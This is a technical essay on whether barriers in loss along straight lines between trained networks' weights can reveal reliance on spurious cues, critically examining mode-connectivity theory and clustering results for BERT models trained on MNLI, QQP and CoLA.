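# Detecting a model's reliance on spurious cues from its position in weight space

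## The problem and the proposed test

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the right answer in a neural network's training data but not in general. In most image collections, certain objects appear with certain backgrounds, so a network can identify an object correctly from the background alone and never use its shape. Such a network does well on in-distribution (ID) data, which come from the same source as the training data, but badly on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a different source where the background no longer predicts the object. The usual way to detect the problem is to build OOD data and test the network on them. In 2022, two research groups suggested examining the trained weights instead, because their position relative to the weights of other networks trained for the same task may show which features the network relies on.

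### Two classifiers with the same score

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Suppose two classifiers are given the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", and both correctly answer that the premise implies the hypothesis. One bases its answer on who paid whom. The other answers yes whenever the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, so it still answers yes, incorrectly, if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge". Suppose also that the two classifiers behave alike whenever the hypothesis contains a word that is not in the premise.

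Ordinary test data will almost never distinguish a classifier that relies on word matching from one that judges implication correctly. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the relevant pairs in MNLI, a standard training set for the task. They found 2,158 pairs in which full word overlap went with implication and 261 in which it did not, so the word-matching rule is right about nine times in ten where it applies. MNLI has about 393,000 training pairs. If exceptions were equally rare in the 9,815 pairs that researchers commonly use to test MNLI models, there would be six or seven of them, and a classifier that got them all wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point. Training also does little to discourage the rule. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model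 can handle those by learning another shortcut about negation.

This happens in real training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT on MNLI a hundred times, varying only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classifying layer. All hundred models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI data. On sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"), accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

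Those swapped pairs come from HANS, a diagnostic set. A diagnostic set is an OOD test set built so that a model using a given heuristic (the rule it in effect follows) gets the answers wrong. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS from sentence templates for three heuristics, including word overlap. For each heuristic, they generated 5,000 pairs on which it gives the right answer and 5,000 on which it gives the wrong one. A word-matching classifier is easy to recognize because it gets nearly all of one half right and nearly all of the other half wrong.

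However, they had to think of the heuristics before they could test for them. They had good grounds for their three, but a classifier can also learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees the word "not", and a test set built around word overlap is not particularly good at detecting that. The problem is worse with images. The same paper mentions a network that labelled a monkey holding a guitar as a human, because guitars in its training pictures tended to appear with people. Hardly anyone would include guitars in a test of an animal classifier unless they already suspected that guitars affected its answers.

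### The height of a barrier

McCoy, Min and Linzen suspected that their hundred training runs had ended at different points in weight space. The loss, a number that measures how badly a model's outputs fit the correct labels, probably has many low points that training is equally likely to reach, so the one a run reaches depends on chance. If different low points go with different heuristics, it might be possible to tell which heuristic a model uses from its position in weight space.

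A network's place in weight space is the point whose coordinates are its weights, so the space has as many dimensions as the network has weights. Each point has a loss on a given dataset. Two trained models $A$ and $B$ of the same design are two points, and the straight line between them consists of the points $\alpha A + (1-\alpha)B$ for $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Each point on the line is a network whose weights are weighted averages of the corresponding weights in $A$ and $B$, and anyone who has both sets of weights can build and run it.

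The barrier height is the largest rise in loss along the line. In 2021 Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, defined it as

$$\mathrm{BH}(A,B)=\sup_{\alpha\in[0,1]}\Big[L\big(\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B\big)-\big(\alpha L(A)+(1-\alpha)L(B)\big)\Big]$$

where $L$ is the loss and the supremum (sup) is in practice just the maximum. Say $A$ has a loss of 0.40, $B$ a loss of 0.50, and the network halfway between them a loss of 0.75. The average of the endpoints is 0.45, so the rise at the midpoint is 0.30, and if no other point rises further the barrier height is 0.30.

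Some papers subtract the plain average of the two endpoint losses at every point on the line. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) and the more recent *BUMP* (2026) do this, but both restrict the definition to models with nearly equal loss. The restriction matters because the plain average can produce a "barrier" where the loss has no hump. If the loss rises steadily from 0.2 at one model to 0.6 at the other, subtracting the plain average (0.4) gives a barrier of 0.2 at the worse model's end of the line, while subtracting the weighted average gives zero. Models with different heuristics can differ a little in ID loss, so the weighted average is safer here.

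The measurement is simple. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, computed the loss on 512 random examples at steps of one tenth along the line. Entezari and colleagues found that the midpoint alone was enough for their image classifiers, because the value there differed from the true maximum by less than 0.0001.

When the barrier is close to zero, the two models have linear mode connectivity (LMC). A basin is a region of weight space whose models all connect in this way. Much of the interest in LMC is unrelated to spurious cues. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that one can average the weights of two models in the same basin into a single model without increasing the loss.

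The test is informative only if the path between the two models is a straight line. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments that joined nearly arbitrary pairs of trained networks by curves of low error. If such a curve exists for almost any pair, we learn almost nothing about what the two models have in common by finding one.

### Networks that differ only in the order of their units

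A barrier can also appear between two models that compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one input, one output and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)=x$$

Here $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ equals $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. An input of 3 gives $3-0=3$, and an input of $-2$ gives $0-2=-2$, so the network returns its input. Its input weights and output weights are both $(1,-1)$. Swapping the two hidden units in a copy of the network changes both sets of weights to $(-1,1)$. The copy adds the same two terms in the opposite order, so it also returns $x$.

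The two networks are far apart in weight space. Halfway between them, every weight is the average of 1 and $-1$, so all four weights are zero and the network outputs 0 for every input. Elsewhere on the line between them, the output is $(2\alpha-1)^2x$, which shrinks towards zero near the midpoint. If the task is to return the input, both networks do it perfectly, so the barrier is as high as the loss of a network that always outputs 0, even though the two networks behave identically.

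Reordering the units of any hidden layer in a large network also leaves its function unchanged, as long as the next layer's incoming weights are reordered to match. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, note that the loss tends to rise steeply along the line between two such versions of a trained network. Ainsworth and colleagues put the number of equivalent orderings of ResNet50, a common image classifier, at $10^{55109}$. The random seed alone determines which one a training run ends up with.

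The remedy is permutation alignment, which reorders one network's units to match the other's before drawing the line between the two networks. One method runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the units whose outputs agree best. Another compares the weights directly and needs no data. Neither method changes what the reordered network computes. Finding the best match between weights is NP-hard for networks of more than two layers, so the algorithms only approximate it. If a barrier remains after alignment, the models may really differ, or the search may have missed the right order.

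Entezari and colleagues conjecture that most solutions found by ordinary training have no loss barrier between them once their units are in matching order. If this held without exception, a model's position in weight space could not reveal its reliance on spurious cues, because models with good and bad heuristics would all share one basin. The evidence for the conjecture is substantial. Ainsworth and colleagues, for example, reduced the barrier between pairs of independently trained image classifiers to zero. But Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, note that networks trained on the same dataset often end up with similar biases. If so, the experiments behind the conjecture mostly compared models that relied on the same features, and they leave open whether a barrier remains between models that rely on different ones.

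Alignment is one of the two usual routes to LMC. The other, according to Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, is a shared early stretch of training. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats a well-known experiment in which several networks train together up to some epoch and then separately. If they split late enough, which can still be early in training, straight lines of low loss connect the finished networks. Very wide networks may need neither route, since *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that widening alone eventually lets two models merge without loss of performance.

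We should therefore expect a barrier between two networks of ordinary width if they started from different weights and have not been aligned, and that barrier carries no information about cues. The hundred BERT models are a favourable case because they all started from the same pretrained weights, so their units matched at the start of every run. When Juneja and colleagues applied an alignment algorithm within each of BERT's attention heads, it left every unit where it was, though they acknowledge that a better ordering may exist.

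### Two proposals

Juneja and colleagues take many models trained on the same task, measure how far the loss rises along the line between each pair, and sort the models into groups with low rises within each group and higher rises between groups. (Their measure, the convexity gap, refines barrier height by taking the largest barrier on any sub-segment of the line.) When they did this with the hundred BERT models, the groups, which they take to be basins, corresponded to different heuristics. One could then infer a new model's heuristic by measuring its barriers to the members of each group and seeing which group it falls into. This requires already knowing the heuristic of at least a few members, because the barriers determine which models belong together but not, for example, which group relies on matching words.

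The other proposal needs only a suspect model and one or more reference models whose heuristics are already known. It relies on a claim by Lubana and colleagues that if two models lack linear connectivity, even after allowing for symmetries such as unit order, they must rely on different mechanisms, which roughly means that they do not ignore the same changes to the input. Suppose the reference is an image classifier known to use shape and ignore background. If a barrier separates the suspect from it after alignment, the suspect differs from the reference in what it ignores, but the difference could lie in a feature other than the background. A missing barrier is harder still to interpret, because the claim does not imply that models without a barrier between them rely on the same mechanisms.

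Both proposals promise detection without OOD test data, and the promise is a narrow one. It means that every loss in the barrier formula comes from ID data. Juneja and colleagues used MNLI's ordinary validation set, and they also found that the loss on the training set alone was enough to predict which models would do badly on HANS. Nobody has to run the suspect on a single shifted example. (Lubana and colleagues also track the loss along the line on images whose cue they have removed or scrambled. Those measurements do need shifted data and fall outside the promise.)

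The test requires the suspect model's weights, labelled in-distribution data and other models of the same design. It also requires knowledge of the reference models' heuristics, which can come from a diagnostic set or from training data in which an experimenter has deliberately planted the cue. Someone must therefore still guess the cue for the reference-model test, but earlier, when choosing the reference. Sorting a population of models partly avoids this problem. If a hundred runs with equal scores split into two basins, an investigator can see the split before anyone has a hypothesis about its cause, and can then compare the two sets of models.

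## What theory lets one infer from a barrier

A barrier describes how loss changes along a path between two models, and the investigator has to infer from it which cues the models use. To support that inference, Lubana and colleagues offer a definition of when two models use the same features, a conjecture about what a barrier implies, and a theorem about a small network.

### Equal sets of invariances

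Suppose that a few independent factors, such as shape and background for an image, determine each input and can be recovered from it. An intervention on factor $i$ sets that factor to some value $\alpha$ and leaves the others unchanged. For example, intervening on the background might turn a photograph of a cow in a field into one of the same cow on a beach, and the correct label would still be "cow".

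A model is invariant to interventions on factor $i$ if they leave its average loss unchanged:

$$\mathcal L\big(f(\mathcal D;\theta)\big)=\mathbb E_{\alpha}\,\mathcal L\big(f(\mathcal E(\mathcal D;\mathcal A_i^{\alpha});\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal D$ for the data, and $\mathcal E(\mathcal D;\mathcal A_i^{\alpha})$ for the same data after the intervention. The average is over the values $\alpha$ that the factor can take.

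Let $\mathcal I(\theta)$ be the set of interventions to which a model with parameters $\theta$ is invariant. Two models are mechanistically similar if $\mathcal I(\theta_1)=\mathcal I(\theta_2)$. A classifier that uses only shape is invariant to changes of background, but one that uses only background is not, so the two are dissimilar. Invariance can be checked one factor at a time, because a model that is invariant to two interventions separately is also invariant to both together.

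This definition is all-or-nothing. A classifier that relies mostly on shape and slightly on background counts as mechanistically similar to one that relies mostly on background and slightly on shape, because changing either factor raises the loss of both. The two would perform very differently on images of cows at the beach. The hundred BERT models, whose accuracies on swapped sentences range from 0% to 66%, seem to differ in degree rather than fall into two distinct types.

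### A conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues show (Proposition 2) that a continuous low-loss path joins even two mechanistically dissimilar models, provided the network has some spare units (one extra per layer is enough in the result they build on). Because this path may curve, the detector has to use straight lines.

Under Conjecture 1, two models with near-zero loss on a dataset must be mechanistically dissimilar if they lack linear mode connectivity (a straight path of low loss between them) even after allowing for architectural symmetries. Theorem 1 applies to networks with one hidden layer. If two such networks with near-zero loss are mechanistically dissimilar, and the attributes they rely on differ in complexity, no reordering of units gives them linear mode connectivity.

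The conjecture is that a barrier implies dissimilarity. Lubana and colleagues present the theorem as verifying it in a simplified setting, but the theorem is a restricted form of the converse, that dissimilarity implies a barrier. Proving either one would leave the other open.

Which of them a detector needs depends on the result it returns:

| Reference model | Result | Desired conclusion | What the conclusion needs |
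|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cue | Barrier | Suspect relies on the cue | Conjecture 1, and grounds for thinking that the models differ in this cue and not in another feature |
| Ignores the cue | No barrier | Suspect ignores the cue | Theorem 1, and a cue that differs in complexity from the proper feature |
| Relies on the cue | Barrier | Suspect ignores the cue | Conjecture 1, and the same grounds |
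| Relies on the cue | No barrier | Suspect relies on the cue | Theorem 1, and the same difference in complexity |

If the reference model ignores the cue, an auditor therefore needs the theorem to clear a model and the conjecture to flag it. If the reference relies on the cue, the theorem and the conjecture swap roles.

### Barriers between models that use the same features

Conjecture 1 fails if two models ignore exactly the same things and still have a barrier between them. Rescaling can produce such a pair. The network $f(x)=u\cdot\mathrm{relu}(vx)$ returns $x$ for positive inputs when $u=v=1$, and also when $u=100$ and $v=0.01$. Halfway between these settings, $u=50.5$ and $v=0.505$, so the output is about $25.5x$. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that barriers of this kind can be arbitrarily high, even with some reordering of units. The conjecture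 therefore needs the phrase "up to architectural symmetries". The appendix of the paper that proposes it allows only for permutations of units, and the rescaled pair contradicts that version, read literally. Lubana and colleagues answer that training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tends to balance the layers, so ordinary training does not reach such unbalanced copies.

Ainsworth and colleagues built a harder case by hand. The task is to answer yes when $x_1$ is negative and $x_2$ is positive, and each network has two hidden layers of two units. Network A tests $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, while network B does the reverse. Both classify every input correctly and depend on the same two inputs, so they are mechanistically similar. None of the four reorderings of the hidden units gives them linear mode connectivity.

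The example does not refute the conjecture, which is meant to cover only solutions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, finds. But the conjecture then depends heavily on this restriction, and Ainsworth and colleagues regard the exact connection between SGD and linear connectivity as unclear. The evidence for Conjecture 1 comes from experiments, mainly on image classifiers with planted cues.

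### How the proof of the theorem works

The network in Theorem 1 has $N$ hidden units and computes

$$f(x;W)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{relu}(w_i\cdot x)$$

Training changes the incoming weights $w_i$ but not the output weights, which are all $1/N$. Labels are 0 or 1, and both models fit the training data exactly.

The first step is to show that two models with linear mode connectivity must have matching activation patterns, meaning that on each training input the same units are on in both models, once the units are in the right order. Both models have zero loss, so if there is no barrier, the loss is zero along the whole line between them and the output equals the label at every point. Suppose a unit receives a total input of 2 in model A and $-2$ in model B. It outputs 2 in A and 0 in B, which average to 1, but halfway along the line its total input is 0, so it outputs 0. No other unit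 can make up the shortfall, because a ReLU unit on the line never outputs more than the corresponding weighted average of its two endpoint outputs. The network's output therefore falls below the label and the loss rises.

The converse also holds. If the same units are on in both models, then every unit's output changes linearly from one value to the other, so the network's output stays equal to the label and there is no barrier.

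The second step is to show that models relying on attributes of different complexity cannot match in this way. An attribute here is one coordinate of the input, and its complexity $K$ reflects how many thresholds are needed to determine the label from it. At complexity 0, a single threshold separates the labels. At complexity 4, the values fall into five bands, centred (up to scale) on $-2,-1,0,1,2$, and the label alternates from band to band. Lubana and colleagues argue that a unit in a network that relies on an attribute of complexity $K$ is on for $1/(2K)$ of inputs. If so, two networks with different $K$ have units that are on for different fractions of inputs, and reordering the units cannot match them.

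This second step is not rigorous. The fraction is undefined at $K=0$, where the paper elsewhere treats every unit as always on, and the argument does not show that all the units of a network are on equally often.

### Fixed output weights and zero loss

The fixed output weights cause a worse problem. A sum of ReLU units with positive output weights is convex, so its value midway between two inputs is never above the average of its values at those inputs. At complexity 4, the label is 0 in the bands around $-1$ and $1$, and 1 in the band around 0. A network of this form that outputs 0 at $-1$ and at $1$ must also output 0 halfway between them, so it cannot fit the attribute. The same argument applies to every complexity above 0 in this scheme. Read strictly, the theorem compares two networks, one of which cannot exist.

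Allowing negative output weights would fix that but break the first step. If two units have identical incoming weights and output weights of $+1$ and $-1$, their contributions cancel everywhere on the line, even if both units are on in model A and off in model B. Activation patterns can therefore differ without a barrier. The theorem still offers a plausible account of how barriers arise, but the inference from "no barrier" to "same cue" is unproven for networks that can learn both attributes.

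Zero loss is also a strong assumption, because it requires a cue that is right on every training example, and real cues have exceptions. A classifier that only matched words would get the 261 exceptions in MNLI wrong. If the endpoints have some loss, the output no longer has to match the label exactly along the line to avoid a barrier.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that tolerates such slack. It compares the network's output at each point on the line with the weighted average of the two endpoint outputs. For a loss that is convex in the output, the rise in loss is at most a constant times the root-mean-square size of that difference. In a ReLU layer, the difference comes only from units that switch on or off along the line. The bound holds for networks of any depth, but it can only guarantee that a barrier is low. It cannot show that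 a change of cue must produce a barrier, because many units can switch without raising the loss.

### Does a network rely only on the simplest attribute?

The theorem also assumes simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label. Lubana and colleagues adopt an extreme form of this assumption from earlier work, in which the trained model ignores all but the simplest attribute when several each predict the label perfectly.

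They tested it on synthetic data with one attribute of complexity 0 and one of complexity 4, using 50,000 inputs of 128 coordinates and networks with 512 hidden units. When both attributes predicted the label during training, scrambling the complex one afterwards left the loss unchanged. Scrambling the simple one increased the loss by almost 19 times its original value. A network trained with only the complex attribute predictive did learn to use it. (If so, it must have had some freedom that the formula above lacks.)

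They then measured loss along straight lines between networks, on data where both attributes predicted the label. The network trained on both attributes connected to the one trained on the simple attribute without any reordering. Two networks trained on the complex attribute from different starting weights connected after reordering. Networks that relied on different attributes did not connect, even after reordering. A detector would need both results, that networks connect when they rely on the same attribute and do not when they rely on different ones. However, 0 and 4 are far apart, and the paper reports no intermediate cases for this check.

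They also report the difference between two models in the share of units that are on for a given input. A difference of zero does not guarantee linear connectivity, although they treat it as a guarantee. Suppose each model has two units and we test two inputs. In model A, one unit is on for both inputs and the other is on for neither, while in model B each unit is on for a different one of the inputs. Half the units are on for each input in both models, yet no reordering of the units makes their activation patterns match. The measured loss along the line between the models is better evidence of connectivity.

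More recent work supports simplicity bias when the shortcut is nearly perfect. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study inputs made of $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is $-x_1x_2$, which is $+1$ when the first two coordinates differ and $-1$ when they match (the XOR function), so neither coordinate predicts it alone. A third coordinate equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and SGD trains both layers instead of keeping the output weights fixed.

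The network provably learns the third coordinate, the shortcut, first and exponentially fast. Both features initially grow at a similar rate, but the shortcut has a large head start. Once the network uses it to classify most examples confidently, those examples contribute little to further learning, which suppresses the growth of the XOR feature. After as much training as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions.

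The full proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of coordinates $d$ grows, so exceptions must become vanishingly rare. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with more exceptions, some units instead learn XOR later in training while others keep the shortcut, so the network ends up with two separate subnetworks. *Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported separate subnetworks for spurious and proper features, and found that networks retain the spurious feature even after fully learning the proper one.

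In an idealized calculation for a single unit, the growth rate of the XOR feature depends on the fraction $\lambda$ of examples that are exceptions. Once the shortcut has levelled off, the rate is $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$ in suitable units of training time. This is about 0.40 if one example in ten is an exception and about 0.09 if one in a hundred is. Starting from a strength of 0.01, the XOR feature overtakes the shortcut after about 13 time units in the first case and 59 in the second.

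It is therefore reasonable to assume that a model relies only on the simplest attribute when that cue is nearly perfect, but not when the cue has regular exceptions. Word overlap in MNLI, for example, fails in about one in ten of the cases where it applies. A suspect model may well contain both the shortcut and the proper rule, and Theorem 1 does not cover comparing such a model with one that uses only the proper rule.

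### Two cues of equal complexity

Theorem 1 leaves out attributes of equal complexity, and there the detector can fail completely. Suppose that $x_1=x_2=y$ in all the training data, where the label $y$ is $1$ or $-1$, and that the model is $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The weights $(1,0)$ use only $x_1$, and the weights $(0,1)$ use only $x_2$. Each model is invariant to interventions on the coordinate that the other uses, so they are mechanistically dissimilar. A point on the line between them has weights $(\alpha,1-\alpha)$ and outputs

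$$\alpha x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2=\alpha y+(1-\alpha)y=y$$

so the loss is zero everywhere on the line. If $x_2$ is the spurious cue and becomes $-y$ in new data, $(1,0)$ is still always right and $(0,1)$ is always wrong.

For any linear model with a convex loss, the loss at a weighted average of two parameter settings is never above the weighted average of their losses, so there is no barrier between them on any dataset. The same is true of two deep networks that share all their hidden layers and differ only in the last, because the last layer is a linear model of the features below it. One network could give the background feature a large weight and the other none, and they would still lie in the same basin.

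Something similar can happen in hidden layers. Bürgin and colleagues point out that the inputs to a layer often vary in only a few directions, so units with different weights can give the same outputs on those inputs and different outputs on others. For instance, a unit that receives no input from one pixel may be able to recover that pixel's brightness from correlated pixels. No amount of in-distribution data can reveal such a difference.

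Lubana and colleagues acknowledge the linear case but consider it infeasible in practice. They argue that if a dataset contains several equally complex predictive attributes, SGD will learn all of them, because it tends towards the solution that separates the classes by the widest margin. In the linear example, this is right if training starts near zero. Since $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, each step changes $w_1$ and $w_2$ by the same amount, and with a squared-error loss, training ends near $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. But fine-tuned models do not start near zero, and because $w_1-w_2$ never changes, a model that starts at $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ ends at $(1,0)$.

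Results on nonlinear networks are less favourable to the reply. *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) studies data in which most images of a class contain several features, any one of which is enough to classify them. It found that ten separately trained image classifiers recognized cars in different ways. It also proved that a single two-layer convolutional network learns only one feature per class, according to the summary in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023), whose own experiments gave a more nuanced picture. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (2022) proves that when each class has two features, the network learns just one of them for nearly all classes. Separate training runs can therefore learn different features even when neither is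 simpler than the other. These results do not show whether a barrier would then separate the runs.

Even if the reply were correct, the detector would still fail. Suppose that training on the original data does produce $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and that an auditor compares this suspect model with a clean reference, $(1,0)$, trained on data in which $x_2$ was random. The weights halfway between them, $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14)$, also have zero loss on the original data, so the test finds no barrier. But when $x_2$ becomes $-y$, the suspect outputs 0 for every input, whatever its label.

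## Ordinary training runs that ended in different basins

Theory leaves open whether barriers and heuristics are related in ordinarily trained networks. Juneja and colleagues (ICLR 2023) looked for a connection in 248 BERT classifiers. One hundred of these are the MNLI models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained. Juneja and colleagues trained the others, 100 to recognize duplicate questions and 48 to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. All 248 started from the same pretrained BERT and, within each task, differed only in random seed, which for the acceptability models affected only the order of the training examples. Nobody planted a cue, so any shortcut came from the ordinary training data.

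### The diagnostic sets

Juneja and colleagues used HANS-LO to measure how much the inference models relied on word overlap. HANS-LO is the half of HANS's word-overlap pairs on which word matching gives the wrong answer, so a model that only matches words scores 0%, while random guessing would score about 50%.

The hundred models scored between 5% and 55% on HANS-LO, with an average of 28%. Accuracy depended heavily on sentence type. It averaged 45% when the premise contained a conjunction ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" paired with "The presidents saw the tourists"), but only 1% on passives ("The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers"). No model got more than 4% of the passives right. So none of the models reliably works out who did what to whom, and any comparison among them is between classifiers that all do poorly, to different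 degrees.

HANS also covers two narrower heuristics. Under the subsequence heuristic, a model assumes that a premise implies any unbroken run of words in it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply "The actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, it assumes that a premise implies any complete clause or phrase in it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "The artist slept".

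The duplicate-question models learned from Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 400,000 question pairs from the website Quora. Here too, word matching is a good rule on ordinary data. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) report in *PAWS* that QQP has about 1,000 pairs in which both questions contain exactly the same words, and that 80% of these are paraphrases. They built a diagnostic set to counter this. A program swaps words or phrases of the same type within a question, so that "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?", and a language model filters out swaps that sound unnatural. Human raters then correct or reject the sentences, and five raters judge whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing.

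PAWS-QQP, the version built from Quora questions, has 677 evaluation pairs. Paraphrases make up 31.3% of the training and evaluation pairs combined. Zhang and colleagues found that a BERT model trained on QQP scored over 90% on QQP but 33% on PAWS-QQP, about what it would get by answering "paraphrase" every time.

The acceptability models were trained on CoLA, which collects example sentences from the linguistics literature, such as "Betsy buttered the toast" (acceptable) and "Betsy buttered at the toast" (unacceptable). *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), which introduced CoLA, sets aside sentences from six other sources to test whether a model can judge sentences and phenomena that its training sources did not cover. These out-of-domain sentences do not target a particular heuristic, so CoLA is weaker evidence about spurious cues than the other two tasks.

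### The convexity gap

Barrier height compares the loss along a line with the losses of the two models at its ends, so it can miss a hump if both models have a fairly high loss. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points, including the endpoints, is 0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5. The weighted average of the endpoint losses is 0.5 everywhere on the line, and the loss never exceeds it, so the barrier height is 0. But between the second and fourth points, the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and falls back to 0.2, which is a barrier of 0.2.

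The convexity gap (CG) includes this hump because it covers every sub-segment of the line:

$$\mathrm{CG}(A,B)=\sup_{\gamma,\beta\in[0,1]}\mathrm{BH}\big(\gamma A+(1-\gamma)B,\;\beta A+(1-\beta)B\big)$$

In the example, the measure is 0.2. Juneja and colleagues chose it to find out whether two models could reach the same low points by moving in a straight line without the loss going up. In the example they could not, because each model has its own low point nearby and the loss rises between the two.

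In practice, Juneja and colleagues allowed small rises in loss within a basin. They required that the loss of any weighted average of models in the basin exceed the weighted average of their losses by at most a tolerance $\epsilon$. This is stricter than checking pairs of models, because three models can have low loss along all three lines between them and still have a hump in the middle of the triangle. When the researchers plotted the loss on planes through three models, they saw a small hump even when all three came from the same group, and a much larger one when the models came from different groups.

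Measuring the loss at steps of one tenth gives eleven points on each line, and so 45 sub-segments with at least one measured point inside them. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs, and measuring all of them took 114 GPU-hours. The sample of 512 examples seems adequate, since repeating the MNLI measurement with 256 examples left every model in the same cluster.

The 512 examples usually contain none of the sentence pairs that would expose word matching. If exceptions to the word-overlap rule are as rare in the validation data as in MNLI's training data, a sample of 512 contains one about a third of the time. The loss rise between a word matcher and a better model must therefore come from the networks between them, which do worse on ordinary examples that both models handle about equally well, and not from the two models' different answers to the exceptions. This lets the test work without shifted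 data, but it also means the loss rise has no direct connection with word overlap. Any difference that makes two models' weights combine badly could cause it. McCoy, Min and Linzen found that two of their models disagreed on about 7% of ordinary MNLI examples on average, so there are many other differences.

Spectral clustering uses the table of gaps to give each model a few coordinates, so that models with small gaps between them lie close together, and then divides the models into a set number of groups, here two. Because it produces two groups even if the models don't form two, Juneja and colleagues also plotted all the pairwise gaps as a heat map. The plot shows blocks of well-connected models for BERT on MNLI and QQP, but no clear blocks for RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining.

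They also calculated each model's cluster position, which is its distance from the centre of one cluster minus its distance from the centre of the other. This number measures how firmly a model belongs to its cluster, and they correlated it with accuracy on the diagnostic sets. The sign of the correlation depends only on which distance they subtract, so the correlations below are absolute values.

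### Two clusters of inference models

Juneja and colleagues began with the five models that scored highest on HANS-LO and the five that scored lowest. The MNLI loss stayed low along straight lines in weight space between models in the same group, and rose along lines between models in different groups. Clustering all hundred models, without using HANS, gave one cluster of 88 and one of 12. The table gives each cluster's average on each task, with the standard deviation (SD) in brackets.

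| Models trained on | Test data | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI | accuracy | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) |
| MNLI | HANS-LO | accuracy | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) |
| QQP | QQP | F1 | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA | CoLA, same sources | MCC | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
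| CoLA | CoLA, other sources | MCC | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

(F1 combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true paraphrases that it finds. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for guessing.)

The MNLI result is the strongest in the study. The smaller cluster averages under 10% on HANS-LO, and the larger one about 30%. Even the best of the twelve models in the smaller cluster is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average, which puts it at about 16%. An investigator could have used the in-distribution gaps alone to pick out twelve models that all depend heavily on word overlap.

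Juneja and colleagues call models with high diagnostic scores "generalizing", but the average model in the larger cluster gets 70% of HANS-LO wrong, which is worse than guessing. Scores within the cluster also vary a lot. If they are roughly normally distributed, eight or nine of the 88 models also score below 16%, and the clustering would have missed them.

One can work out from the published summary figures how much of the variation in HANS-LO accuracy the clusters account for. (Juneja and colleagues do not report this number.) The variance between clusters depends on the sizes of the clusters and the difference between their averages, and the variance within them is a weighted average of the two squared standard deviations:

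$$\frac{0.88\times0.12\times(0.301-0.096)^2}{0.88\times0.12\times(0.301-0.096)^2+0.88\times0.110^2+0.12\times0.033^2}=\frac{0.0044}{0.0044+0.0108}\approx0.29$$

Cluster membership therefore explains roughly 29% of the variance. The same figures give an overall average of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.12, which match the values McCoy, Min and Linzen report for the hundred models.

Cluster position predicts a model's HANS-LO accuracy better than cluster membership does. Juneja and colleagues report a correlation of 0.67 between position and accuracy, so position accounts for about 45% of the variance. They also note that models in the larger cluster behave a little more like word matchers the closer they are to the boundary. This pattern fits models that differ by degree better than models that follow two distinct strategies.

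### What separates the clusters

The clusters also differ on the constituent heuristic, but in the opposite direction. Models that avoid it tend to be in the smaller cluster, with the word matchers. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger cluster is "syntax-aware". Its models use the structure of a sentence, but incorrectly, while those in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. On this reading, the basins separate two faulty strategies.

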